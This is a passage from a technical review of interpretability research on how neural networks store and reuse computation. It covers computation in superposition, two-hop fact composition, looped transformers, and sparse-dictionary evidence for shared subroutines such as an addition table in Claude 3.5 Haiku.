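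| Share of the host's 16.8 million weights per layer | 0.2% | 6.25% |

The factor of 32 is optimistic. With 16,384 circuits, the noise formula gives 0.5, so by the second layer the noise in an active circuit would be half as large as its signal. Limiting the noise to 0.2 of the signal allows about 2,600 circuits, and limiting it to 0.1 allows about 650, only slightly more than the 512 possible with dedicated neurons. But the advantage grows with the host's width, because doubling the width doubles the number of dedicated circuits and quadruples the number of packed ones.

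Packing makes room for extra circuits by using weights that would otherwise be zero. If each circuit had its own neurons, all the connections between different circuits would be zero, and nearly the whole matrix would go unused. The circuits together have Td² weights per layer, which the formula limits to D²/z², or one-sixteenth of the host's weights in this example. Interference keeps the total below the size of the host. Even without interference, information theory would limit the total, because a network can't specify more unrelated operations than its weights have bits for.

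Packing therefore lets many unrelated mechanisms share neurons, but each one still needs its own parameters. In this example, every circuit needs 64 weights' worth of information per layer, whether it has its own neurons or shares them with hundreds of other circuits. This supports the claim that superposition reduces the number of neurons a network needs but not the number of bits it must store.

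### Whether training finds packed solutions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that seemed to have learned such weights. It had 50 neurons and 100 input features. Each feature was active 1% of the time, with a value x between −1 and 1, and its target output was x + ReLU(x). A fixed random embedding mapped the features into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The stream carried each x to the output, so the neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

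An obvious solution is to use each of the 50 neurons for one feature and ignore the other 50 features. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this and treated all 100 features about equally, though it output about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They weren't sure it was the same as computation in superposition, because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

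Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the embedding. The 100 embedding directions overlap slightly, so the residual stream adds a little of every other feature to each output, and the neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling some of it. The task is mathematically the same as training a plain one-layer network on

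y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a "mixing matrix" that contains these overlaps.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution, which has a loss of 0.0833 per feature. A network trained with M also returned to that loss as soon as they continued training it without M. The mixing therefore did not merely help training find a good way to compute the ReLUs. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased, up to about 0.03. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions in which the mixing was strongest.

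The explanation is incomplete. A network built by hand from M alone beat the obvious solution but didn't match the trained one, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. But removing M directly tests the suspected cause, and it eliminated the whole advantage.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got a network of the same size to share its neurons among features. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the residual connection, so the target was just ReLU(x), and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose one solution has an error of 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest, while another has an error of 0.75 on all of them. Their average squared errors are 0.5 and 0.56, so ordinary training favours dropping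 half the features. Their average fourth-power errors are 0.5 and 0.32, so the new loss favours spreading the error across all the features.

The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean measures how unevenly the error was spread. This ratio is 1 for a network that computes half the features perfectly and ignores the other half. It was 0.999 with squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 2.

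The fourth-power network gave each feature a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron took part in the codes of 10 to 12 features. The input weights fell into two clear groups, about 0.34 for neurons in a feature's code and about −0.02 for the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another feature's code of the same length, the second feature became the strongest output in every pair they tested. Given the list of codes, they could also replace all the weights with a formula that had only three adjustable numbers, and this raised the loss by 13%. The loss of the obvious solution was about 28 times that of the trained network. Sharing neurons did make the outputs less accurate. Active outputs were only about 81% of their correct size, and this shrinkage limits the leakage into inactive outputs.

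This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition. The network halves the number of neurons but uses more than five times as many large weights per feature. Each feature has about 5.5 large input weights and a similar number of large output weights, about 11 in total, compared with 2 for a dedicated neuron. But most of these weights don't represent new information. Codes designed without reference to the trained network worked almost as well, as one might expect when all 100 functions are the same.

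Training doesn't always produce the sparse codes that theorists use. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the universal-AND task. The network had 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which an AND should be active. Every neuron ended up connected to every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 or −0.25.

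For any pair of inputs, the neurons form four groups according to their weights for the two. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference, the outputs of the groups are:

| f₁ | f₂ | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

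Adding the two outer groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives the exact AND. Other combinations of the four groups give other logical functions. All 1,000 neurons contribute to every output, so the interference from the third active input mostly averages out. Newgas estimates that this method has a lower error than the sparse construction at these sizes. The network still learned this method when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own, but once ten or more inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions.

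Neurons were the only scarce resource in this experiment. The readout had a separate weight for every combination of neuron and output, about 10 million in all, so the result doesn't show what training would do if parameters were also scarce.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found sparse codes again in a network trained on a different task. The network had to give equal probability to a few chosen tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. Each token's code was a small set of neurons, and the hidden layer marked every neuron in the chosen tokens' codes. A token got a high probability if all its neurons were marked. Occasionally the chosen tokens' codes together covered another token's whole code, so that token got a high probability too. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, produces false positives in the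 same way.

These networks have one hidden layer, and the noise that limits packed circuits appears only from the second layer on. A deep network would need to remove this noise, so researchers have looked for signs of error correction in language models. Hänni and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 Small as weak evidence, because slightly changing an activation vector hardly changed the model's output. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported evidence from similar experiments that large language models correct errors in specific features. Error correction would make packed computation possible in these models, but finding it doesn't show that separate computations share neurons, or how many do.

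## Shared subroutines: using one mechanism for many inputs

A network's weights have to specify each of its mechanisms, however densely it packs them. Sharing a subroutine reduces the number of mechanisms it needs. For example, a network that uses the same weights to answer "Who is Bob's boss?" and "Who is Alice's boss?" has to learn how to look up a boss only once, though it still has to store each person's boss.

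### The parts of a reused mechanism

For one mechanism to serve many inputs, the network has to detect which inputs require it, convert their arguments to a common format, carry out the operation, and send the result to wherever the next step uses it.

For example, a language model could use one subroutine to look up people's bosses. It would need this lookup to answer "Who is Bob's boss?" or complete "Bob reports to", but not to process "Bob bosses everyone around". The subroutine's arguments are a person and a relation, in this case Bob and "boss". The text may refer to the person as "Bob", "Mr Ray" or "he", and the same lookup can work for all three only if earlier layers turn them into roughly the same activations. An MLP can then produce the boss's name, and attention heads may have to move it to the position where the model gives its answer.

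A shared mechanism also needs weights to recognize, format and route each kind of input. Suppose the operation itself takes b bits to store, and this extra work takes c bits per kind of input. For k kinds of input, separate mechanisms take about kb bits and a shared one takes b + kc. With b = 2,000, c = 500 and five kinds of input, separate mechanisms take 10,000 bits and a shared one takes 4,500. With only one kind of input, the shared mechanism takes 500 bits more than a dedicated one, and if c is as large as b, sharing never saves bits.

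Large stores of facts are a favourable case because b grows with the number of facts, while c hardly grows. For example, learning which words of a question to attend to should take about as many bits for questions about 250,000 people as for questions about 1,000. Johnston and colleagues leave c out of their bit counts because it grows so little.

### Reuse across positions but not across depth

Some reuse comes from the architecture itself. A transformer applies the same weights at every position and in every prompt, so each layer uses the same weights 1,000 times in a 1,000-token document. What a layer learns about looking up bosses therefore works at the start of one text and at the end of another.

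Each layer has its own weights. If layers 5 and 20 both need to look up Carol's boss, each has to store the answer and learn it separately during training. A two-hop question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" may therefore require a second copy of the facts.

A model can avoid the problem by writing down the intermediate answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Once it has written "Bob's mother is Carol", the name "Carol" is part of its input and passes through every layer, so the layers that found Carol can now look up her boss. This works because the architecture reuses the same layers at every position, though it doesn't reuse them at different depths.

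### The cost of a table, one store and two copies

With N people and R kinds of relation, each answer takes log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 people. A network that can't loop has a third option besides the table and the reused function. It can keep two copies of the facts, one in earlier layers for the first hop and one in later layers for the second. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, counting relations only, the costs are:

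| Mechanism | Formula | Bits | Weights needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all two-hop answers | N R² log₂ N | 2.88 million | 1.44 million |
| Two copies of the facts at different depths | 2 N R log₂ N | 0.34 million | 0.17 million |
| One fact store, applied twice | N R log₂ N | 0.17 million | 0.085 million |

Without a loop, the network needs two copies of the facts to compose them, but these are still 8.5 times smaller than the table of two-hop answers. This advantage grows with the number of relations, and with only two, the table and the two copies take the same number of bits. The gap also widens quickly with more hops. A table of three-hop answers for the same 1,000 people would take 49 million bits, while three copies of the facts would take about half a million.

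Using two copies also allows more freedom in how Carol is represented. The earlier copy can use any internal code for Carol that the later copy can read. A single store that feeds its output back into itself must produce Carol in the format it accepts as input.

### Which solution small transformers learn

To see which of these solutions training produces, Johnston and colleagues invented populations of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four properties (birth city, birth date, employer and university). The relations were random, so a person's "child" usually didn't have that person as a "parent". They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, mostly in four layers, on simple English questions generated from templates. Every fact appeared in a one-hop question, and two-hop questions outnumbered one-hop questions ten to one. Training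 continued until the loss had almost stopped falling, typically after about 10 million steps.

The main test used storage capacity to infer the mechanism, counting only relations. A network with 200,000 weights can store about 400,000 bits. If it answers every two-hop question about 1,000 people, it can't be using a table of all the answers, which would take 2.88 million bits. A network half that size can store about 200,000 bits. If networks of that size fail, a single store of the relations also looks unlikely, because it would need only 170,000 bits.

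Most networks succeed only partly, so Johnston and colleagues converted each network's loss into bits under each hypothesis. Apart from lucky guesses, composition gives the right answer only when both lookups succeed. If a network gives the right two-hop answer a probability of 0.64, each lookup must succeed with probability about 0.8. They could then calculate from the loss how many bits of each copy the network was still missing.

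The results fitted two copies far better than the table or the single store. For each dataset, the smallest networks did little better than guessing. As networks got larger, their estimated content rose almost to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as they ran out of facts to learn. The calculation assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, although one-hop questions gave only 1.6 in this set-up. That gap is small next to the differences between the hypotheses, since two copies take nearly twice as many bits as one store and the table takes several times more. Networks with 12 layers showed a similar but less consistent pattern, perhaps because Johnston and colleagues had tuned the training settings for four.

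The three mechanisms also make different predictions about two-hop questions that are absent from training:

| Mechanism | When it can answer a new two-hop question |
|---|---|
| Table | Never |
| Two copies | When other two-hop questions have used the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop |
| One store, applied twice | When both facts have appeared anywhere, including in one-hop questions |

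Johnston and colleagues tested these predictions by withholding seven kinds of item from the two-hop training questions, such as particular people, relations, pairs of person and relation, or complete questions. Networks that answered directly behaved as expected if they had two copies. They could answer complete questions they had never seen, but they failed whenever training had withheld any part of a hop from its position in the two-hop questions. For example, a network might know from one-hop questions who Bob's mother is, yet be unable to use that fact as the first hop of a two-hop answer because no two-hop training question had started with it.

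The networks probably also memorized some individual answers. Their loss was higher on new questions than on training questions, and in most cases the gap widened as the networks grew.

With chain of thought, the estimated storage fitted a single copy of the facts, as expected if writing the intermediate name lets the same layers do both lookups. Storing the facts once did not guarantee that the networks could use them for every input, however. They always generalised when training had withheld a particular fact from the second hop, but never when it had withheld a person from the first. Results for the other items varied from run to run. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the networks had also learned which names tend to appear in which position, and that these associations competed with the rule.

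Johnston and colleagues tried to identify the mechanism from activations by training linear readouts, or probes, to recover the intermediate person, but this didn't work. The probes did no better on networks that composed facts than on networks that memorized answers, even though the two differed clearly in capacity and generalisation. They recovered the intermediate person barely more easily than an arbitrary relation of the first person. Linear readouts can miss information that a nonlinear layer could use, so these results are weak evidence about whether the activations contained the intermediate person.

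The memorizing networks came from a version of the experiment with 4 relations instead of 17. Training still included ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, but with fewer relations there were far fewer distinct two-hop questions. Each one therefore came up 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question, compared with about 0.6 times as often with 17 relations. The small networks in this version learned little about the one-hop facts. Their estimated storage matched that of a table of independent answers, and they failed on every kind of new question.

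Two copies would have taken half as many bits as the table, counting relations only, so the networks' solution was not the most compact one. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the networks first memorized the frequent two-hop answers, which used up their capacity. To learn the one-hop facts, they would then have had to forget answers they already knew, which raises the loss before composition can lower it. Limited capacity can therefore keep a network from reaching a more compact solution.

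### Why the second hop fails

Evidence for the two-copy solution dates back to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues trained small transformers that learned to compose facts through grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They could read the intermediate entity from the middle layers, but the networks failed on two-hop questions about facts that had appeared only in one-hop form during training.

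Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar set-up to find out where the process fails. They created 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, written as short strings of symbols. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions, none of which used a reserved 5% of the facts. The network first memorized its training questions and later learned to answer new ones built from the other 95%. Later still, it began to answer questions that used a reserved fact in the first hop, but it never learned to answer those that used one in the second.

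Zhang and colleagues traced the partial success to the network learning to represent an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. At layer 5, they replaced the activation for the intermediate entity in one question with the activation for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the swap became harmless, first for the ordinary facts and then for the reserved ones, and accuracy on the corresponding new questions rose at about the same times.

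The second hop fails because the upper layers never learn the reserved facts. When the network answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could predict the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly on one-hop questions, but much less well on two-hop questions. Training on one-hop questions therefore does not require the upper layers to store the facts. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the reserved facts, presented as internal activations instead of symbols, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

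This result only partly agrees with Johnston and colleagues, whose networks failed when training had withheld a fact from either hop. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In the symbolic data, a one-hop fact is identical to the beginning of a two-hop question. A transformer's activations at a position depend only on the text up to that point, so the network has to do the same first lookup for both. In the English questions, the answer comes after a question mark, so the network could do a one-hop lookup there without connecting it to the first hop of a longer question.

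A more direct remedy is to make the layers share weights. In a looped transformer, activations pass through the same block of layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four, so that the layers that had learned a fact would run again for the second hop. They also tried a Llama-style network and questions in ordinary English, based on facts from the database Wikidata. The looped networks reached these accuracies:

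| Network and data | Reserved fact in first hop | Reserved fact in second hop | Reserved facts in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, English | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, English | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Sharing weights also changed the format of the intermediate result. Zhang and colleagues compared the intermediate entity's activation as it entered the upper half with the same entity's activation when it appeared as an input symbol. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

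But looping doesn't always produce a common format. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose intermediate entity had never played that role in a two-hop training example. An ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen built looped models that pass the intermediate entity to the next loop as a token embedding, the vector that normally represents a word at the input. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when training scored only the final answer. When training scored every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model still recalled both facts.

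The test was probably harder than the one Zhang and colleagues used. In their test, each entity had 20 facts and on average only one was reserved, so nearly every entity would have served as an intermediate in some training question. The loop could learn a usable format for each entity. A loop lets the network use the same lookup twice, but the network still has to learn during training to turn the first lookup's output into an input for the second.

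### What looping adds to a language model

If looping lets a network reuse its facts, it should help the network use those facts without increasing how many it can store. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), with the same kind of invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had used to measure capacity. They trained GPT-2-style networks of 1 to 40 million parameters, passing activations through the layers either once or four times. Both versions stored about 2 bits per parameter.

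Looping did help with nested arithmetic. In this task, the network had to evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + c, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and give the result without writing any steps. The basic arithmetic facts are few, but a long expression needs them over and over. On the longest expressions in the hardest version, accuracy was:

| Separate layers | Accuracy with one pass | Accuracy when looped to 12 layers' worth of computation |
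|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | – |

The three-layer looped network did far better than a network of 12 separate layers with four times as many layer weights. The 12-layer network could in principle have learned the same function, with four identical copies of the three-layer block. The looped network's advantage must therefore come from what training finds within a fixed budget. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights gives training a smaller set of functions to search. On three-hop questions about invented people, the looped networks also needed fewer distinct training examples to generalise.

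They also trained looped language models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. With four passes, these matched standard models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks, though the standard models were trained on different data. The loop works best when it runs about as many times as it did in training, unlike a function in a program, which can run any number of times. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 41% after one pass, 67% after four and 64% after eight.

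Running a block four times also costs as much computation as running four separate blocks. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much of the benefit of separate blocks a loop recovers. They trained 116 language models, each performing 20 layers' worth of computation per token. In the looped models, two layers at each end ran once, and a block in the middle ran r = 2, 4 or 8 times. They then fitted the loss L with

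L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

Here N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec is the number in the looped block, and D is the number of training tokens. The other constants come from fitting the data. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. At φ = 1, running a block r times would be as good as using r separate blocks, and at φ = 0 the repeats would add nothing.

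The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through one block are therefore worth about 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks. In one comparison, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. So looping needs fewer parameters but more training computation to reach the same performance, at least for predicting ordinary text.

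The exponent depends on how the model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues improved the connections between passes, and fell to 0.38 when they used a common shortcut that trains only on the later passes. It also doesn't measure stored bits. On tests of factual knowledge it was higher than 0.46, which seems to conflict with the finding that looping adds no capacity. The most likely explanation is that these models were still well below their capacity, so repeated passes could help them learn facts they already had room for. The tests of reasoning were too noisy at this scale to show whether looping helped.

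A network can also share only some of its parts across layers. Jaggi (2026), in *Tying the Loop*, did this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In a 32-layer test model, the middle 28 layers alternated between two layers' worth of experts. When these layers also shared their attention weights and routers, the loss was 0.121 higher than without sharing. Giving each layer its own router reduced the increase only to 0.116, but giving each its own attention weights as well reduced it to 0.058. This last version had 70% fewer parameters than the model with no sharing. In larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, sharing experts across groups of four layers had almost no effect on quality.

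This is consistent with splitting a mechanism into parts. Layers can share much of the operation if each layer fetches the arguments in its own way. Sharing may also depend on spare capacity, because experts full of unrelated facts would have none left to share.

### Two-hop answers in larger language models

Language models can also know two facts and fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on invented facts about people's spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions about where a person's spouse was born, while for the other 243 it included only the separate facts. The models learned the facts about those 243 couples and could combine them using chain of thought, but without it their answers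 were no better than chance.

The order of the layers can't be the only obstacle. If a model stored each fact once, at a random depth, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the spouse facts into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. They suspect that activations suited to outputting a name don't work as the input to another lookup, a format mismatch like the one in the symbolic networks.

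The models did better when one of the facts came from their original training. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes say directly who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65%. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, roughly a third of what it would have answered if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both. Balesni and colleagues leave the cause open, but the old facts may already have had copies in later layers, since ordinary text often requires a model to use a fact about something it has only inferred.

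A correct answer doesn't prove that a model performed two lookups. When both invented facts appeared in the same training document, direct answers rose above chance, but the model could have learned a direct link from the person to the city. For real facts, the answer to the whole question may have appeared in the training data. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it remains unclear whether language models split such questions into single hops or encode a combined relation such as "mother's boss" as a single relation. Encoding combined relations is closer to storing answers in a table and loses most of the saving from reuse.

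Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to store copies of them in the weights, because attention can read them at any layer. Allen-Zhu tested this in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026, on models trained by the end of 2025. The models included Llama-style transformers and three types of linear model, which summarise earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Each type came in sizes of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with and without extra connections between neighbouring tokens (Canon layers). All were trained from scratch on at least a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and none was later trained to follow instructions or reason.

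The prompt gave three people's birth years and paired each of them with a new person born in the same year. It included a short instruction but no worked examples, and it ended with an unfinished sentence that the models had to complete with the birth year of one of the new people. They could produce at most ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

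The models rarely followed the link between facts in a prompt, and all except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Finding a single stated year was easier, and all the models scored at least 99% when a prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them.

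These results describe moderately sized base models and don't set a limit for current models. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had far more training, scored above chance on a similar test by Balesni and colleagues that put the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu also reports that a transformer with Canon layers and fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at an artificial multi-hop retrieval task when its training included examples of the task. The architecture can evidently learn to chain retrievals, but a trillion tokens of web text seem to provide little training in this.

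## How each route shows up in dictionary features

Johnston and colleagues could distinguish a single store of facts from two copies because they had invented the facts and knew how many bits each mechanism would need. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, so researchers looking for shared mechanisms in large language models usually study the dictionary latents of sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

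### What each route predicts

If a model packs many unrelated features into the same dimensions, most latents should rarely be active, their directions should overlap, and each should have a narrow effect, such as making one surname more likely. Larger dictionaries should keep revealing new rare latents. If a model reuses a mechanism, some latents should be active in contexts that have little in common and affect later layers the same way in each.

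In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found signs of both routes. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 11.7 million live latents, so the average one was active on fewer than one token in 39,000. Rarer concepts generally needed a larger dictionary to get their own latent. But many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to it in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

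### A table of digit sums that works in many contexts

The clearest case of a reused latent comes from addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later layer. For a given prompt, they mapped which active latents influenced one another and the answer, then tested the map by changing latents' activations in the original model.

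The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes how the model completes "calc: 36+59=". Some latents estimate the size of the answer, while others work out its last digit. One latent on the last-digit path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues checked such latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

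A single latent can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. It adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so together they equal the first two totals combined. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold too, which makes the latent active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate step, which in the transcoder consists of latents for particular pairs of digits. A later latent for "ends in 5" takes input from "6 and 9", "7 and 8" and other pairs.

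Interventions mostly confirmed this picture. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the 6-and-9 latent spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same latent active in texts that don't look like arithmetic at all:

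- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.
- In a table of monthly costs, the figures rose by $8,970, from $26,880 to a number beginning with 35.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the year of publication came next. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

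When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 latent in the citation with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The latent therefore does the same job in a citation as in a plain sum. The model can also use the result of an addition without writing it down. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", latents for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but other latents indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to calculate 27.

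This mechanism looks like a lookup table used as a shared subroutine. The model seems to store the result for each pair of digits instead of deriving it, and it uses the same entries in sums, tables and citations. Listing the last digit for all 100 ordered pairs of digits takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits, so a separate table for each of 20 kinds of text would take about 6,600 bits. How much sharing saves depends on how many bits the model needs to fetch the right operands in each kind of text. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and how it identifies the numbers to add.

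The model could also store the table's entries in superposition. Only a few pairs of digits are relevant at once, so the latents for different pairs could have overlapping directions and share neurons with unrelated features. A model can thus use both superposition and shared subroutines for the same mechanism.

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test every input. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the 6-and-9 latent for a general "ends in 5" latent, because the texts that activated it usually continued with a 5. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples show that reuse occurs in a production model, but not how common it is.

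### Latents that several languages share

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They picked out 27 latents that seemed to represent smallness, largeness or the idea of an opposite regardless of language. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified map for every prompt.

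The researchers then swapped parts of the computation. Replacing the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and replacing the latents that track language changed the language of the answer. The model apparently has one operation that works on arguments from all three languages. However, the synonym latents took effect only at about four times their normal strength, a threshold that was similar in each language.

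To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair of texts, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku. This is relevant to capacity pressure because the model with more room shared more. But the two models may also differ in training, and each needs its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

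Grammar provides similar evidence from open models. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained linear readouts to detect grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense, in 23 languages and listed the 32 latents that most influenced each readout. Lists for the same property in different languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was on the list for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

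In Llama, switching off every latent that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the readouts' accuracy to 61%, near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. This tests what the readouts depend on, but the model itself may use different information. To address this, Brinkmann and colleagues used the latents to change grammatical properties in the model's translations.

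The dictionary's training data can also affect how much sharing it reveals. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mostly on English text, which makes a dictionary less likely to learn separate latents for, say, Turkish plurals. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained their transcoders on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each latent by how evenly it was active across the five languages, from 0 for a latent active in only one to 1 for a latent equally active in all. A latent equally active in just two would score about 0.43.

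In 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data, and even in a model trained without English, so the shared latents can't simply be English ones. A 4-layer model didn't show the pattern. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that it appears only above a certain model size, but they trained the small model on translated children's stories and the larger ones on web text, so the difference in data may also have contributed.

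### One mechanism divided among many latents

A dictionary can represent one mechanism with many latents, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. Someone who counted these latents might conclude that the model has many separate ways of producing "during", when it may have only one.

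The training objective can favour splitting. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two. Extra rare latents in a larger dictionary are therefore weak evidence that the model has packed in more features.

The addition table may itself result from splitting. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues pointed to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Suppose each last digit corresponds to an angle, at 36 degrees per digit. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324, and their sum of 540 degrees is a full turn plus 180, which is the angle for 5. The same rule works for all 100 pairs of digits. A transcoder can "shatter" such a structure into separate latents for different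 inputs, because it is trained to preserve information but not geometry.

The model's own neurons are subject to the same constraint on sums as the latents, so the model does need an intermediate step, but that step doesn't have to contain one unit per pair of digits. Haiku could therefore be storing a table or using a more general algorithm. The evidence for reuse holds in both cases, because the swap worked in the journal citation.

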